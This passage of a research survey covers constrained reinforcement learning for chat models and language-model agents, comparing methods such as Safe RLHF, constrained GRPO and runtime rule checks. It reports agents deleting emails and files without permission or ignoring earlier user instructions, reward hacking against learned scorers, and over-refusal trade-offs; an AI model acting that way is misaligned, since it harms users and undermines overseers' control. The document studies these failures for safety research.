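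The effect of capability is less clear here than for gaps in the cost. A more capable agent may be better at working out the intended rule. *SpecBench* offers this as an explanation for the smaller gaps of stronger models, which seemed better at inferring what the tests were for. But if a more capable agent has learned the wrong rule, it will follow that rule more effectively. Better exploration may not correct the mistake. Some alignment researchers argue that an agent explores to pursue the aim it has already learned, so it has no reason to check whether that aim is right. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid fences would look for faster routes around them and learn nothing about playgrounds.

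None of the three remedies for an imperfect cost reliably prevents this. A policy can stay close to a trusted one in training and still differ from it in a new city. An agent can learn the wrong rule from a cautious cost function, just as it can from an accurate one. Nayebi's theorems rule this failure out only by assuming that the agent comes close to maximising the five terms.

More varied training helps, as it did in CoinRun. A designer can also keep measuring the cost after deployment and block any action that would exceed the limit. This works whatever rule the agent has learned, but only if the check can detect the harm before it happens, and a capable agent may still find plans that the check misses.

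## What has the training of chat models taken from constrained reinforcement learning?

Nobody has a formula for distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones, so researchers who train chatbots under cost limits usually learn the cost from human judgments. They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains to score highly on the reward model. The language model is the policy, and each of its actions adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the answer. Most versions also penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point.

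### Two judgements for each answer

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who has to pick the better answer must weigh instruction-following against safety, and different annotators will weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge the two separately.

Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference.

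The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Like Li and colleagues' later method for robots, the cost model uses the labels to set the limit at zero, so harmful answers tend to get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The labels were essential, because a model trained on the rankings alone predicted them with only 55.4% accuracy, and no cut-off on its scores would have made a sensible limit. The cost model from the first round, which also learned from the labels, reached 95.6%.

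Ideally, no answer to any prompt would have a cost above zero. That is hard to train for, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. With R for the reward model's score, C for the cost model's score and d for a safety margin, the problem is to

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ −d.

The margin was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in later rounds. The multiplier follows a variant of the usual rule:

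ln λ becomes ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d).

Suppose λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the margin is 3, so the limit on the average cost is −3. If the average cost is −1, it is 2 over the limit, and λ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to about 0.92. The algorithm updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero. It then trains the language model on (R − λC) ÷ (1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ stops the model's updates from growing with λ.

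### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that gave harmful answers about half the time. In each of three rounds, they collected new judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and tuned the language model under the constraint. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data. Each round took about three weeks of annotation and checking but less than a day of training.

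Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Many of the prompts came from the 14 harm categories or from earlier attacks, so neither number measures how often the model would give harmful answers in everyday use. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that Beaver-v3 would beat Alpaca-7B in about 80% of comparisons for harmlessness and 89% for helpfulness, so it hadn't become safer merely by refusing everything.

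Some of this improvement came from judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Training on a single overall preference made the model more helpful but did much less for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. These comparisons used only the first round. The large drop in harmful answers over three rounds was also partly due to the new attack prompts, which a developer could use with any training method.

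Over-optimisation was still a risk with the cost limit in place. Dai and colleagues warn that continued training against the same reward and cost models can easily lead to reward hacking. They therefore compared versions of the model from different points in training, partly by having people judge a small set of answers, and kept one that had trained enough but not too much.

### Holding a proxy where it still works

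*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used constraints to make this kind of stopping more precise. It studied rewards that combine several models, each scoring a different quality of the text. Each score can stop being a good guide at a different point in training, so there may be no single good time to stop. The method holds each score near its own "proxy point", the value beyond which a higher score goes with worse text.

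The experiment was small and used GPT-2, an early language model, to supply the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as that line, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, Moskovitz and colleagues averaged several other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

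To find the proxy points, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained models to maximise one score at a time, with no penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2.
2. They tracked the evaluation measure during training. It rose at first and then fell, for both scores.
3. They fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation measure from both scores together, and took its highest point as the pair of targets.

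The third step matters because the scores are correlated. The best pair of scores differed from the two separate peaks, and using it as the target gave better results.

The most successful version of the training reverses the usual roles by making closeness to the original GPT-2 the objective and constraining each score to equal its target. Its multipliers can be negative, so they can push a score back down after it overshoots. This method did better on the evaluation measure than ordinary training with fixed weights, although both had ten preliminary runs to find their settings. It also held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results.

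These thresholds mark where a measurement stops being useful, not how much harm anyone will accept. The only way to find that point is to consult the judgements that the measurement was supposed to replace. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. This still takes less human effort, because people can rate a sample of answers now and then while the reward models score every answer in training. But the evaluation here was automatic and took little effort, and a different model or dataset might have different proxy points, each needing new ratings.

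They also tested a way to find the targets within a single run. A search algorithm picks a pair of targets, trains the model until it reaches them, checks the evaluation measure and then picks another pair. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. But the range of workable targets was fairly narrow, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

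### When a refusal pays for a harmful answer

In Safety Gym, a safe step has a cost of zero, so it can't offset an unsafe one. Safe RLHF's cost model gives harmless answers negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model answers one prompt with an extremely cautious refusal that has a cost of −10, and another with a harmful answer that has a cost of 5, its average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero despite the harmful answer.

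Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did little to reduce the number of unsafe answers, because the model already met it.

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The penalty is then

λ × the average of max(C, 0).

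In the example, the two answers now average 2.5 instead of −2.5. The algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers, then trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost. The weight λ rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers and never falls, so it isn't a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense.

Peng and colleagues prove that the penalised problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. The proof lets the penalty weight λ grow without limit, but the working algorithm caps it to keep training manageable. With λ capped, a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer.

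They tuned Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, a newer model with 3 billion parameters. SACPO, one of the methods they compared, trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The table gives the share of answers that two judges rated safe.

| Starting model | Training | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
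| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | rectified | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | rectified | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The rectified method did better with both judges. On Alpaca-7B it also raised the average reward slightly, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B illustrates the objection. Its average cost was −12.5, far below zero, yet more than 9% of its answers had a positive cost.

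The absolute figures are harder to interpret. The cost model used to score the answers was also used in training, so the third column partly shows how well each method optimised its own target. GPT-4 scored answers to a largely different set of prompts, so the gap between the columns may reflect the prompts as well as the scoring model. Still, it would be unwise to call the best model 96% safe when another reasonable test gives 72%.

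### A fixed penalty and a theorem

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticize the cost model. Training on rankings makes it give one of two harmless answers a higher cost, which can cause that answer to be classed as unsafe. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. The cost model also seems to react to alarming words. One test prompt asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock. The answer said it can't be done without a lockpick and recommended calling a locksmith, but Safe RLHF's cost model classed it as unsafe.

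Pandit and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. It is based on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and gives each answer a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). They kept most of Safe RLHF's training procedure but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight:

average reward − λ × max(average score − d, 0).

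Here d is the highest average score allowed. The fixed penalty that failed for the delivery robot applied to every courtyard crossing, whereas this one applies only to the part of the average above the limit. If the robot crosses with probability p, its objective is now 4 + 6p − λ × max(p − 0.25, 0). For any λ above 6, the single best choice is to cross on exactly a quarter of runs, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact weight.

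In training, the penalty applies in full while the estimated average is over the limit and not at all otherwise. The limit still applies to an average, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues accept this because they think enforcing a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this objective. According to the theorem, if no reward exceeds M in absolute value and λ is at least M ÷ ε, the policy that maximises the objective earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy, and its average score is at most d + ε. (If rewards can be negative, λ seems to need to be twice as large, because two rewards can then differ by 2M.) With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment, without using M, so their results don't show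 that the trained model meets the theorem's condition. The theorem also applies only to the policy that maximises the objective, which training may not reach.

Even if training did reach it, the certificate would cover only the classifier's average score on the kinds of prompt used in training. It would not establish that low scores mean harmless answers. To investigate that, Pandit and colleagues had a human expert check both cost models' verdicts on 1,000 answers from each chatbot.

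| Chatbot | Cost model | Answers it called safe | Confirmed safe by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | new classifier | 786 | 714 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 217 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | new classifier | 898 | 842 |

Pandit and colleagues report that their classifier agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. This appears to be the share of its "safe" labels that the expert confirmed (1,556 out of 1,684). By the same measure, Safe RLHF's cost model scores slightly higher, at about 94% (303 out of 324), but the new classifier identifies far more of the safe answers. The expert still judged at least 56 of the new chatbot's 1,000 answers unsafe after the classifier had labelled them safe, and no limit on the classifier's score would have removed them.

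The chatbot seems to be an improvement on Safe RLHF. In 1,172 comparisons, people preferred its answer for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. On 120 new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), 106 of the chatbot's answers were judged safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. The new classifier made those judgments, so the human comparisons are better evidence.

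### Leaving out the reward model

Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory because it needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the chatbot. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) avoids training the reward and cost models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

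DPO relies on a formula for the ideal result of RLHF. If training maximises reward minus λ times cost, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

its original probability × exp((reward − λ × cost) ÷ β).

A change in an answer's probability therefore reveals the score that would have produced it. Du and colleagues use this in two stages. They first apply ordinary DPO to the helpfulness comparisons, which gives a helpful model. They then train a new model on the harmlessness comparisons, reading the cost of an answer (up to a constant for each prompt) as

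(β ÷ λ) × ln(probability under the helpful model ÷ probability under the new model).

Training adjusts the new model until the answers people find more harmful have dropped furthest in probability. A larger λ requires a larger drop for the same difference in cost. In the full algorithm, people then label a sample of the new model's answers as safe or unsafe, the algorithm raises or lowers λ, and the second stage repeats.

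The drift penalty also ensures that each λ has exactly one best policy, much as the bonus for randomness did for the delivery robot. In theory, then, some fixed weight gives the best permitted chatbot, and training adjusts the multiplier to find that weight.

Du and colleagues prove that the true average cost gets as close to the limit as desired, given enough rounds, labels and comparisons. This guarantee is stronger than that of Certifiable Safe RLHF because it concerns the cost behind people's judgements rather than a classifier's score. But it assumes that a standard formula describes those judgements and that the comparisons cover the possible answers well. The bound also includes a term for the number of possible prompts and answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token answers, so no real dataset could make the bound informative for a chatbot.

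They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, using the Beaver reward and cost models to score the answers. Because collecting human labels during training is expensive, one version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a fixed penalty with no threshold. This version fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor, whereas Safe RLHF does not. Another version adjusts λ using a cost model that Dai and colleagues had already published, so it avoids training a cost model but still depends on one. Both versions beat all the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat falsehoods. On Safe RLHF's own test prompts, both did worse than Beaver-v3.

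### Choosing among finished answers

A developer can also apply the Lagrangian after training, when the chatbot replies. The model writes several answers, and the system picks the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. Suppose one answer has reward 8 and cost 3, and another has reward 5 and cost −1. The system picks the more harmful answer if λ is below 0.75 and the safer one if λ is above it. To enforce a limit on average cost, the developer can raise λ until the chosen answers meet the limit on a set of test prompts.

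This leaves the language model unchanged, and the developer can tighten the limit without retraining. But selection can only choose among the answers the model generates. If 90% of its answers to some prompt are harmful, there is a 35% chance that all ten attempts will be harmful. Pandit and colleagues, who also developed a method for selecting answers, report that ten attempts were enough in their experiments. More attempts are more likely to include a safe answer, but as Wachi and colleagues found with safety filters, they also give the system more chances to pick a harmful answer that the cost model has missed.

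### A borrowed method without its guarantees

The training of chat models has kept constrained reinforcement learning's separation of goals more consistently than its optimisation method. All these researchers score different qualities separately. Dai, Moskovitz and their colleagues adjust Lagrange multipliers, but Peng and colleagues use a weight that only increases, and Pandit and colleagues use a fixed weight. Du and colleagues got competitive results with both fixed and adjustable weights.

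Much of the theory of constrained Markov decision processes is of little use in training chat models, because it concerns costs that build up as an agent moves between states. In Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models score an answer only once, at its last token, so apart from the drift penalty, the problem amounts to a single choice among complete answers. Dai and colleagues also limited their work to single exchanges and left longer conversations for later.

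None of these methods guarantees a limit on how often a deployed chatbot will harm someone. The evidence for them comes from tests on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

It is unclear whether leading laboratories use cost limits to train their chat models. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic reported using adversarial safety prompts in RLHF, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 when discussing setting the weights between scores by hand. Neither practice requires a constraint, and those reports date from 2022 and 2023. Moskovitz's experiment on GPT-2 provides little evidence of how Google DeepMind trains its products, although one of the co-authors worked there.

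## What has carried over to language-model agents that act over many steps?

A language-model agent is closer than a chatbot to the original setting of constrained reinforcement learning. It takes actions such as searching an inbox, editing a file or running a command, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. An email it deletes at step 5 is still gone at step 50. Many of the things users want from an agent are already constraints, such as leaving certain files alone, spending no more than $50 and asking before sending anything. A program can often check a log of the agent's actions for violations.

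Long tasks also give an agent many chances to break a rule, so even a low failure rate matters. The damage can be permanent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites real cases of agents deleting emails without permission, damaging databases and removing files by mistake.

### How group scoring can cancel a multiplier

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers (or, for an agent, a group of complete runs). The algorithm gives each one an advantage,

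(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation,

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. This saves training a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

The obvious way to add a constraint is to subtract λ × cost from each reward and adjust λ as usual. But dividing by the standard deviation can undo the adjustment. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows this with a short derivation. Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, p is the estimated probability that an answer gives harmful help, and the ordinary reward is 1 − p. If the constraint also penalises p, the penalised reward is

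1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p.

Let m be the group's average p and σ its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the penalised reward is (1 + λ)σ, so the advantage is

−(1 + λ)(p − m) ÷ ((1 + λ)σ) = −(p − m) ÷ σ.

The multiplier cancels out. For example, if two answers have p equal to 0.2 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ is 0, and 0 and −2 when λ is 4. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the model learns the same thing either way.

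The cancellation is complete here because the reward and the cost measure the same quantity. When they measure different quantities, the multiplier can still change which run scores higher. Suppose a group contains two runs. In one, the delivery robot crosses the courtyard, with reward 10 and cost 1. In the other, it goes around, with reward 4 and no cost. At any λ below 6, the advantages are +1 for crossing and −1 for going around. At any λ above 6 the signs are reversed, so the multiplier affects which run is reinforced but not how strongly.

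### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine GRPO with the Lagrangian method. They use the same yes/no costs as Roy and colleagues' work on video game characters, so each threshold is the permitted rate of a behaviour. To keep the multipliers effective, they standardise the reward and each cost separately within the group and only then combine them:

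advantage = standardised reward − λ × standardised cost.

(With several costs, each has its own multiplier. The reward also gets a weight, and all the weights are scaled to add up to 1.) In the delivery example, the advantage is now 1 − λ for crossing and λ − 1 for going around, so a larger multiplier lowers the advantage of crossing and raises that of going around.

The two routes now balance at a λ of 1 instead of 6. This is harmless in itself, because the algorithm adjusts λ based on the measured cost. But the method no longer optimises exactly the Lagrangian score that the theory describes, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty for a violation also depends on the other runs in the group. If one run in 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is about 3.9, but if half of them break it, each of those has a standardised cost of 1. A violation therefore counts for more when it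 is rare, which a designer may well want.

If every run in a group breaks the rule, or none does, the algorithm learns nothing from the cost. A disaster that happens in one run in 1,000 would appear in only about 1.6% of groups of 16.

The researchers first compared the two ways of combining signals in a small gridworld, where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting both lava and low battery to a rate of 1% each. With the simpler method, which combined reward and costs before standardising them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards their limits as the agent used its allowance. The simpler method was therefore too cautious here, and its multipliers were a misleading guide to how strongly it was enforcing each limit.

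The main test used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from camera images. It set a 1% limit on each of three violations: collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, and driving in the wrong direction. The table gives the share of ordinary test scenes without each violation, and an overall driving score between 0 and 1. PPO-Lagrangian is the method from the Safety Gym comparison.

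| Training | No collision | Stayed in drivable area | Right direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
| GRPO with limits, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| GRPO with limits, standardised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |

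Limits clearly worked better than the fixed weights the researchers tried, and separate standardisation helped most with keeping the car in the drivable area. But the car still left that area in 7.2% of scenes, about seven times the rate the designers asked for in training, and it narrowly missed another target. On harder synthetic scenes, it stayed in the drivable area only 83% of the time. PPO-Lagrangian had about a third as many collisions on the ordinary scenes, though it made less progress along the route.

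Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school maths problems, rewarding brevity and setting limits on wrong answers and bad formatting. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly when the signals were standardised separately, and 73.1% when they were combined before standardisation. This shows that separate standardisation also matters outside driving, though the maths task has nothing to do with safety. Neither experiment involved an agent using software tools.

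### A scorer that ranks well and counts badly

Han tested limits on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers requests containing text and images. Each episode is a single answer, so the model is not an agent either, but the same standardisation problem arises. The limits allowed harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals on at most 10% of legitimate ones. Another language model, which Han didn't train for the task, supplied the probabilities of harm and refusal. A separate judge then assessed answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts. The table gives averages over three training runs.

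| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% |
| Standard GRPO, limits, corrected scores | 10.2% |
| Separate standardisation, limits, raw scores | 7.6% |
| Separate standardisation, limits, corrected scores | 4.8% |

As the derivation predicts, the multiplier on harm in the second row rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the estimated harm rate in training stayed at 15% to 21%, well above the limit.

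The last two rows differ because of the scorer. It ranked answers fairly well, which is all GRPO needs within a group, but the multiplier responds to the scorer's average. On legitimate requests, the scorer estimated an average refusal probability of 18%, while the model refused about 2% of the time. If a scorer overstates a rate by b, the multiplier can settle only when the true rate equals the limit minus b. Here that would be 10% − 16%, or −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, while the limit on harm pushed it to refuse more.

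Li and colleagues had a similar problem with their robots, where a learned cost could rank every run correctly and still get the average wrong. To correct the average, Han uses a few hundred labelled answers from training to derive a formula that converts the scorer's probabilities into realistic rates without reversing their order. Han uses the converted values for the penalty and the comparison with the limit, but keeps the raw scores in the ordinary reward because the conversion gives many different answers the same score.

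Han isolated the effect by distorting another scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising them to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, sent both multipliers to their maximum. Cubing them made the model look safe from the start, so the limit became inactive and 12.2% of answers were harmful. A scorer's ranking accuracy therefore doesn't determine what a threshold on its output will enforce.

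This study also gives some support to the argument that setting a limit takes less tuning than choosing a fixed weight. In one run under a limit, the multiplier peaked at 2 and settled at 1.42. Training with a fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers, about the same as the 7.6% under the limit. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, so the final multiplier would have been a poor choice of weight. With the other scorer, the weight of 2 gave 9.7%.

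The absolute harm rates are less certain than the comparisons. The judge read only text, and it caught about 72% of the harmful answers in a sample of 200 that a human annotator checked. A stricter judge that also saw the images classed 12.6% of one corrected model's answers as harmful, compared with 7.1% for the text judge. Correcting the scores still reduced harm as measured by both judges.

### A robot arm that practises in predicted video

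*SafeDojo* (2026) uses Lagrangian GRPO for a task that does unfold over many steps: moving objects with a robot arm without hitting obstacles. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The arm practises inside a neural network that predicts video of what would happen next, because practising on a real robot would cause collisions. A second network uses the predicted images to assess whether the task is succeeding. A third, trained on simulated runs, half of which contained collisions, estimates the probability of a collision at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, so that a brief crash isn't averaged out over hundreds of safe steps. The algorithm standardises reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO, and raises the multiplier when the average cost exceeds 0.2.

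In simulation, the arm finished its task without touching an obstacle in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45.00% for the best earlier method. In about 11% of runs, it finished but hit something. With obstacles in places the arm had not trained on, it finished safely in 49.62% of runs, about the same as the best earlier method's 49.50%. On a physical robot, it finished safely in 70% of trials over five tasks, but there were few trials.

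At the end of training, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit. This number is one network's prediction about video generated by another. The paper rightly warns that it does not show that the deployed robot meets a limit on real collisions.

The experiments also give less support than one might expect to the idea that an adjustable multiplier removes the need for tuning. On one task, fixing the multiplier lowered safe success only from 48% to 46%. The multiplier's starting value mattered far more:

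| Starting multiplier | Runs that finished safely |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 26% |

Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With the step size in *SafeDojo*, a cost 0.1 below the limit lowers the multiplier by 0.005 per update, so a bad starting value can last for much of training.

### Rewards that look like constraints

Some developers of tool-using agents build safety into an ordinary reward. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, train agents to plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then either use a tool or refuse. For each task, the agent makes four attempts, and a language model compares them in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. The reward is

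points for comparisons won + points for correct format − a penalty for long turns.

The method gives no separate reward for refusing or checking. The agent learns to do either when doing so helps it win comparisons. The method uses GRPO and aims at safety, but it is not constrained optimisation because it has no threshold or multiplier.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, refused 87% of harmful tasks, up from 74%, and its score for harmful behaviour halved. Phi-4, another open model, refused 19% of harmless tasks after training, down from 43%. But it also refused fewer harmful tasks (88%, down from 94%), and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in its input, succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%. This may be a good trade for a model that refused too much, but how much harm was accepted in return depended on the judge's preferences and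 the weights in the reward. With a limit on harmful behaviour, the designer would have decided that in advance.

Agarwal and colleagues argue for comparing whole runs because a single score can fail to show *when* an agent went wrong. An agent that follows a malicious instruction for three steps and then stops may reach much the same outcome as one that refuses immediately. When they replaced the comparisons with a single score per run, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. They didn't test a constrained method, which could preserve the same distinction by adding a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so that the agent that stopped late would have a total cost of 3 and the one that refused immediately a cost of 0.

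A gate, which sets the reward to zero if the agent breaks a rule, also resembles a constraint. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a business agent that can look up and change customer records. In one part of its training, a simulated customer makes a request that requires a tool the agent doesn't have yet. The agent should explain the problem or ask for more information. If it changes a record prematurely, its reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward depends on whether it uses the missing tool correctly once that tool becomes available.

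The gate penalises a premature action as much as complete failure, but no more. Suppose a careful agent never acts prematurely and scores 0.5 on average, while a hasty one acts prematurely in 20% of conversations and scores 0.9 in the rest. The hasty agent's average reward is 0.72, so training favours it. Limiting premature actions to 1% of conversations would rule it out. An agent whose expected score is already zero also loses no reward by trying a forbidden action.

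On the driving task, Girgis and colleagues tried a gate that reduced the reward to zero for any serious violation. The model scored 0.612, lower than before reinforcement learning, and they suggest that so many zeros left it with too little to learn from. The business setting is different, and Chen and colleagues report no experiment on the gate alone. Their finished model completed 87% of 97 customer-service and sales tasks, up from 79%, or about eight more tasks. But its score fell from 71.7% to 63.8% on a public test of whether a model avoids calling tools when none is relevant. Calling an irrelevant tool isn't the same as changing a record too soon, but the result gives no reason to assume that the model has become better at avoiding actions it shouldn't take.

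### Rules enforced while the agent runs

A designer can also block forbidden actions when the model chooses them, without changing the model's training. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) do this with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. It can express rules such as "never delete an email until the user has approved the deletion". At each step, a language model chooses an action from a fixed list. If the choice would break a rule, the program rejects it and prompts the model again.

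Their agent works out the grammar of specialised query languages from examples. Most of its rules save time. For example, it may not test the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed, and it must return an answer when its time runs out. The extra rules made the agent 3.8 times faster with no statistically significant loss of precision, meaning that nearly everything its grammars accepted was still valid. But for one of the three languages, the share of valid programs that the grammars accepted fell from 56% to 18%.

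Enforcing rules in this way is not constrained reinforcement learning, because the agent doesn't learn from a rejection and nothing maximises reward under a limit. It is often stronger for rules that a program can check, because a correct checker blocks every violation it recognises, whereas a limit on an average permits some. Guaranteeing that the agent never trains on its test data is even simpler, because none of its tools can read that data. But the designer can only take away a tool that the agent never needs, and no logical formula can recognise an email that will upset a customer.

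### Instructions that arrive after training

Users also set limits in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything, and the agent complies at first. Many messages later, the user asks it to carry on tidying, and it deletes emails without asking, even though nobody has attacked the agent or withdrawn the instruction.

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 103 such scenarios, covering email, files, finance and other areas. They ran each in four versions, making 412 in total, by varying whether the earlier conversation was short or long and whether the user repeated the safety instruction when returning to the task. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the instruction.

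| Earlier conversation | Instruction repeated | Instruction not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The model could follow the instructions and remember them over a short conversation. It failed mainly when it had to find them in a long one. The failure rate was 11.5% under a strict definition that counts only cases where the model acted safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. Across the seven models in the study, this rate ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. A low rate isn't always a good sign. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 8.5%, but it completed only 13% of the long tasks safely even with a reminder, so it had few chances to fail in this way. The "long" conversations were only about 6,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that runs all day.

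A cost function written before training can't list every instruction future users will give, but it could include a general cost for breaking any instruction still in force. The benchmark's checks could supply that cost as a yes/no signal. An agent trained this way might learn to look back for earlier instructions, or it might learn to follow only the kinds of instruction that appeared in training.

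Shen and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training. One part stores safety instructions and adds the relevant ones to the user's latest message. Another checks each proposed action against them before it takes effect. With both parts, GPT-5.5 had no failures in 103 scenarios, though a true failure rate of almost 3% could also produce that result. For Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model on the strict measure, the failure rate fell from 27.8% to 1.9%.

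### Small tests and listed harms

Only three of these projects train with a limit and an adjustable multiplier, and none of the three involves an agent that works with files, email or customer records.

| Work | Limit and multiplier in training? | Who or what defines a violation | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girgis and colleagues | yes | the driving benchmark's own checks | driving scenes |
| Han | yes | a language model, corrected with another model's labels | 1,037 prompts |
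| *SafeDojo* | yes | a network trained on simulated collisions | 16 simulated tasks at each of two levels |
| Agarwal and colleagues | no | a language model comparing runs | several public benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | no | a programmed gate | 97 business tasks |
| Cheang and colleagues | no | rules the researchers wrote | three query languages |
| Shen and colleagues | no | instructions and checks the researchers wrote | 103 scenarios |

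In every case, people or models had already decided what counted as a violation, so these projects provide little evidence about whether limits help against harms nobody has thought of. The tests mostly cover the same harms as the training or the rules. For instance, the robot arm's collision labels don't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. In the long-conversation benchmark, an agent that asks before deleting emails but sends a private one to the wrong person could still count as safe, because the checks cover only the stated instruction.

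There are two partial exceptions. Agarwal and colleagues tested their agents on a separate privacy benchmark, where the leak rate fell from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. The training tasks covered eight risk categories, so privacy may not have been new to the agents.

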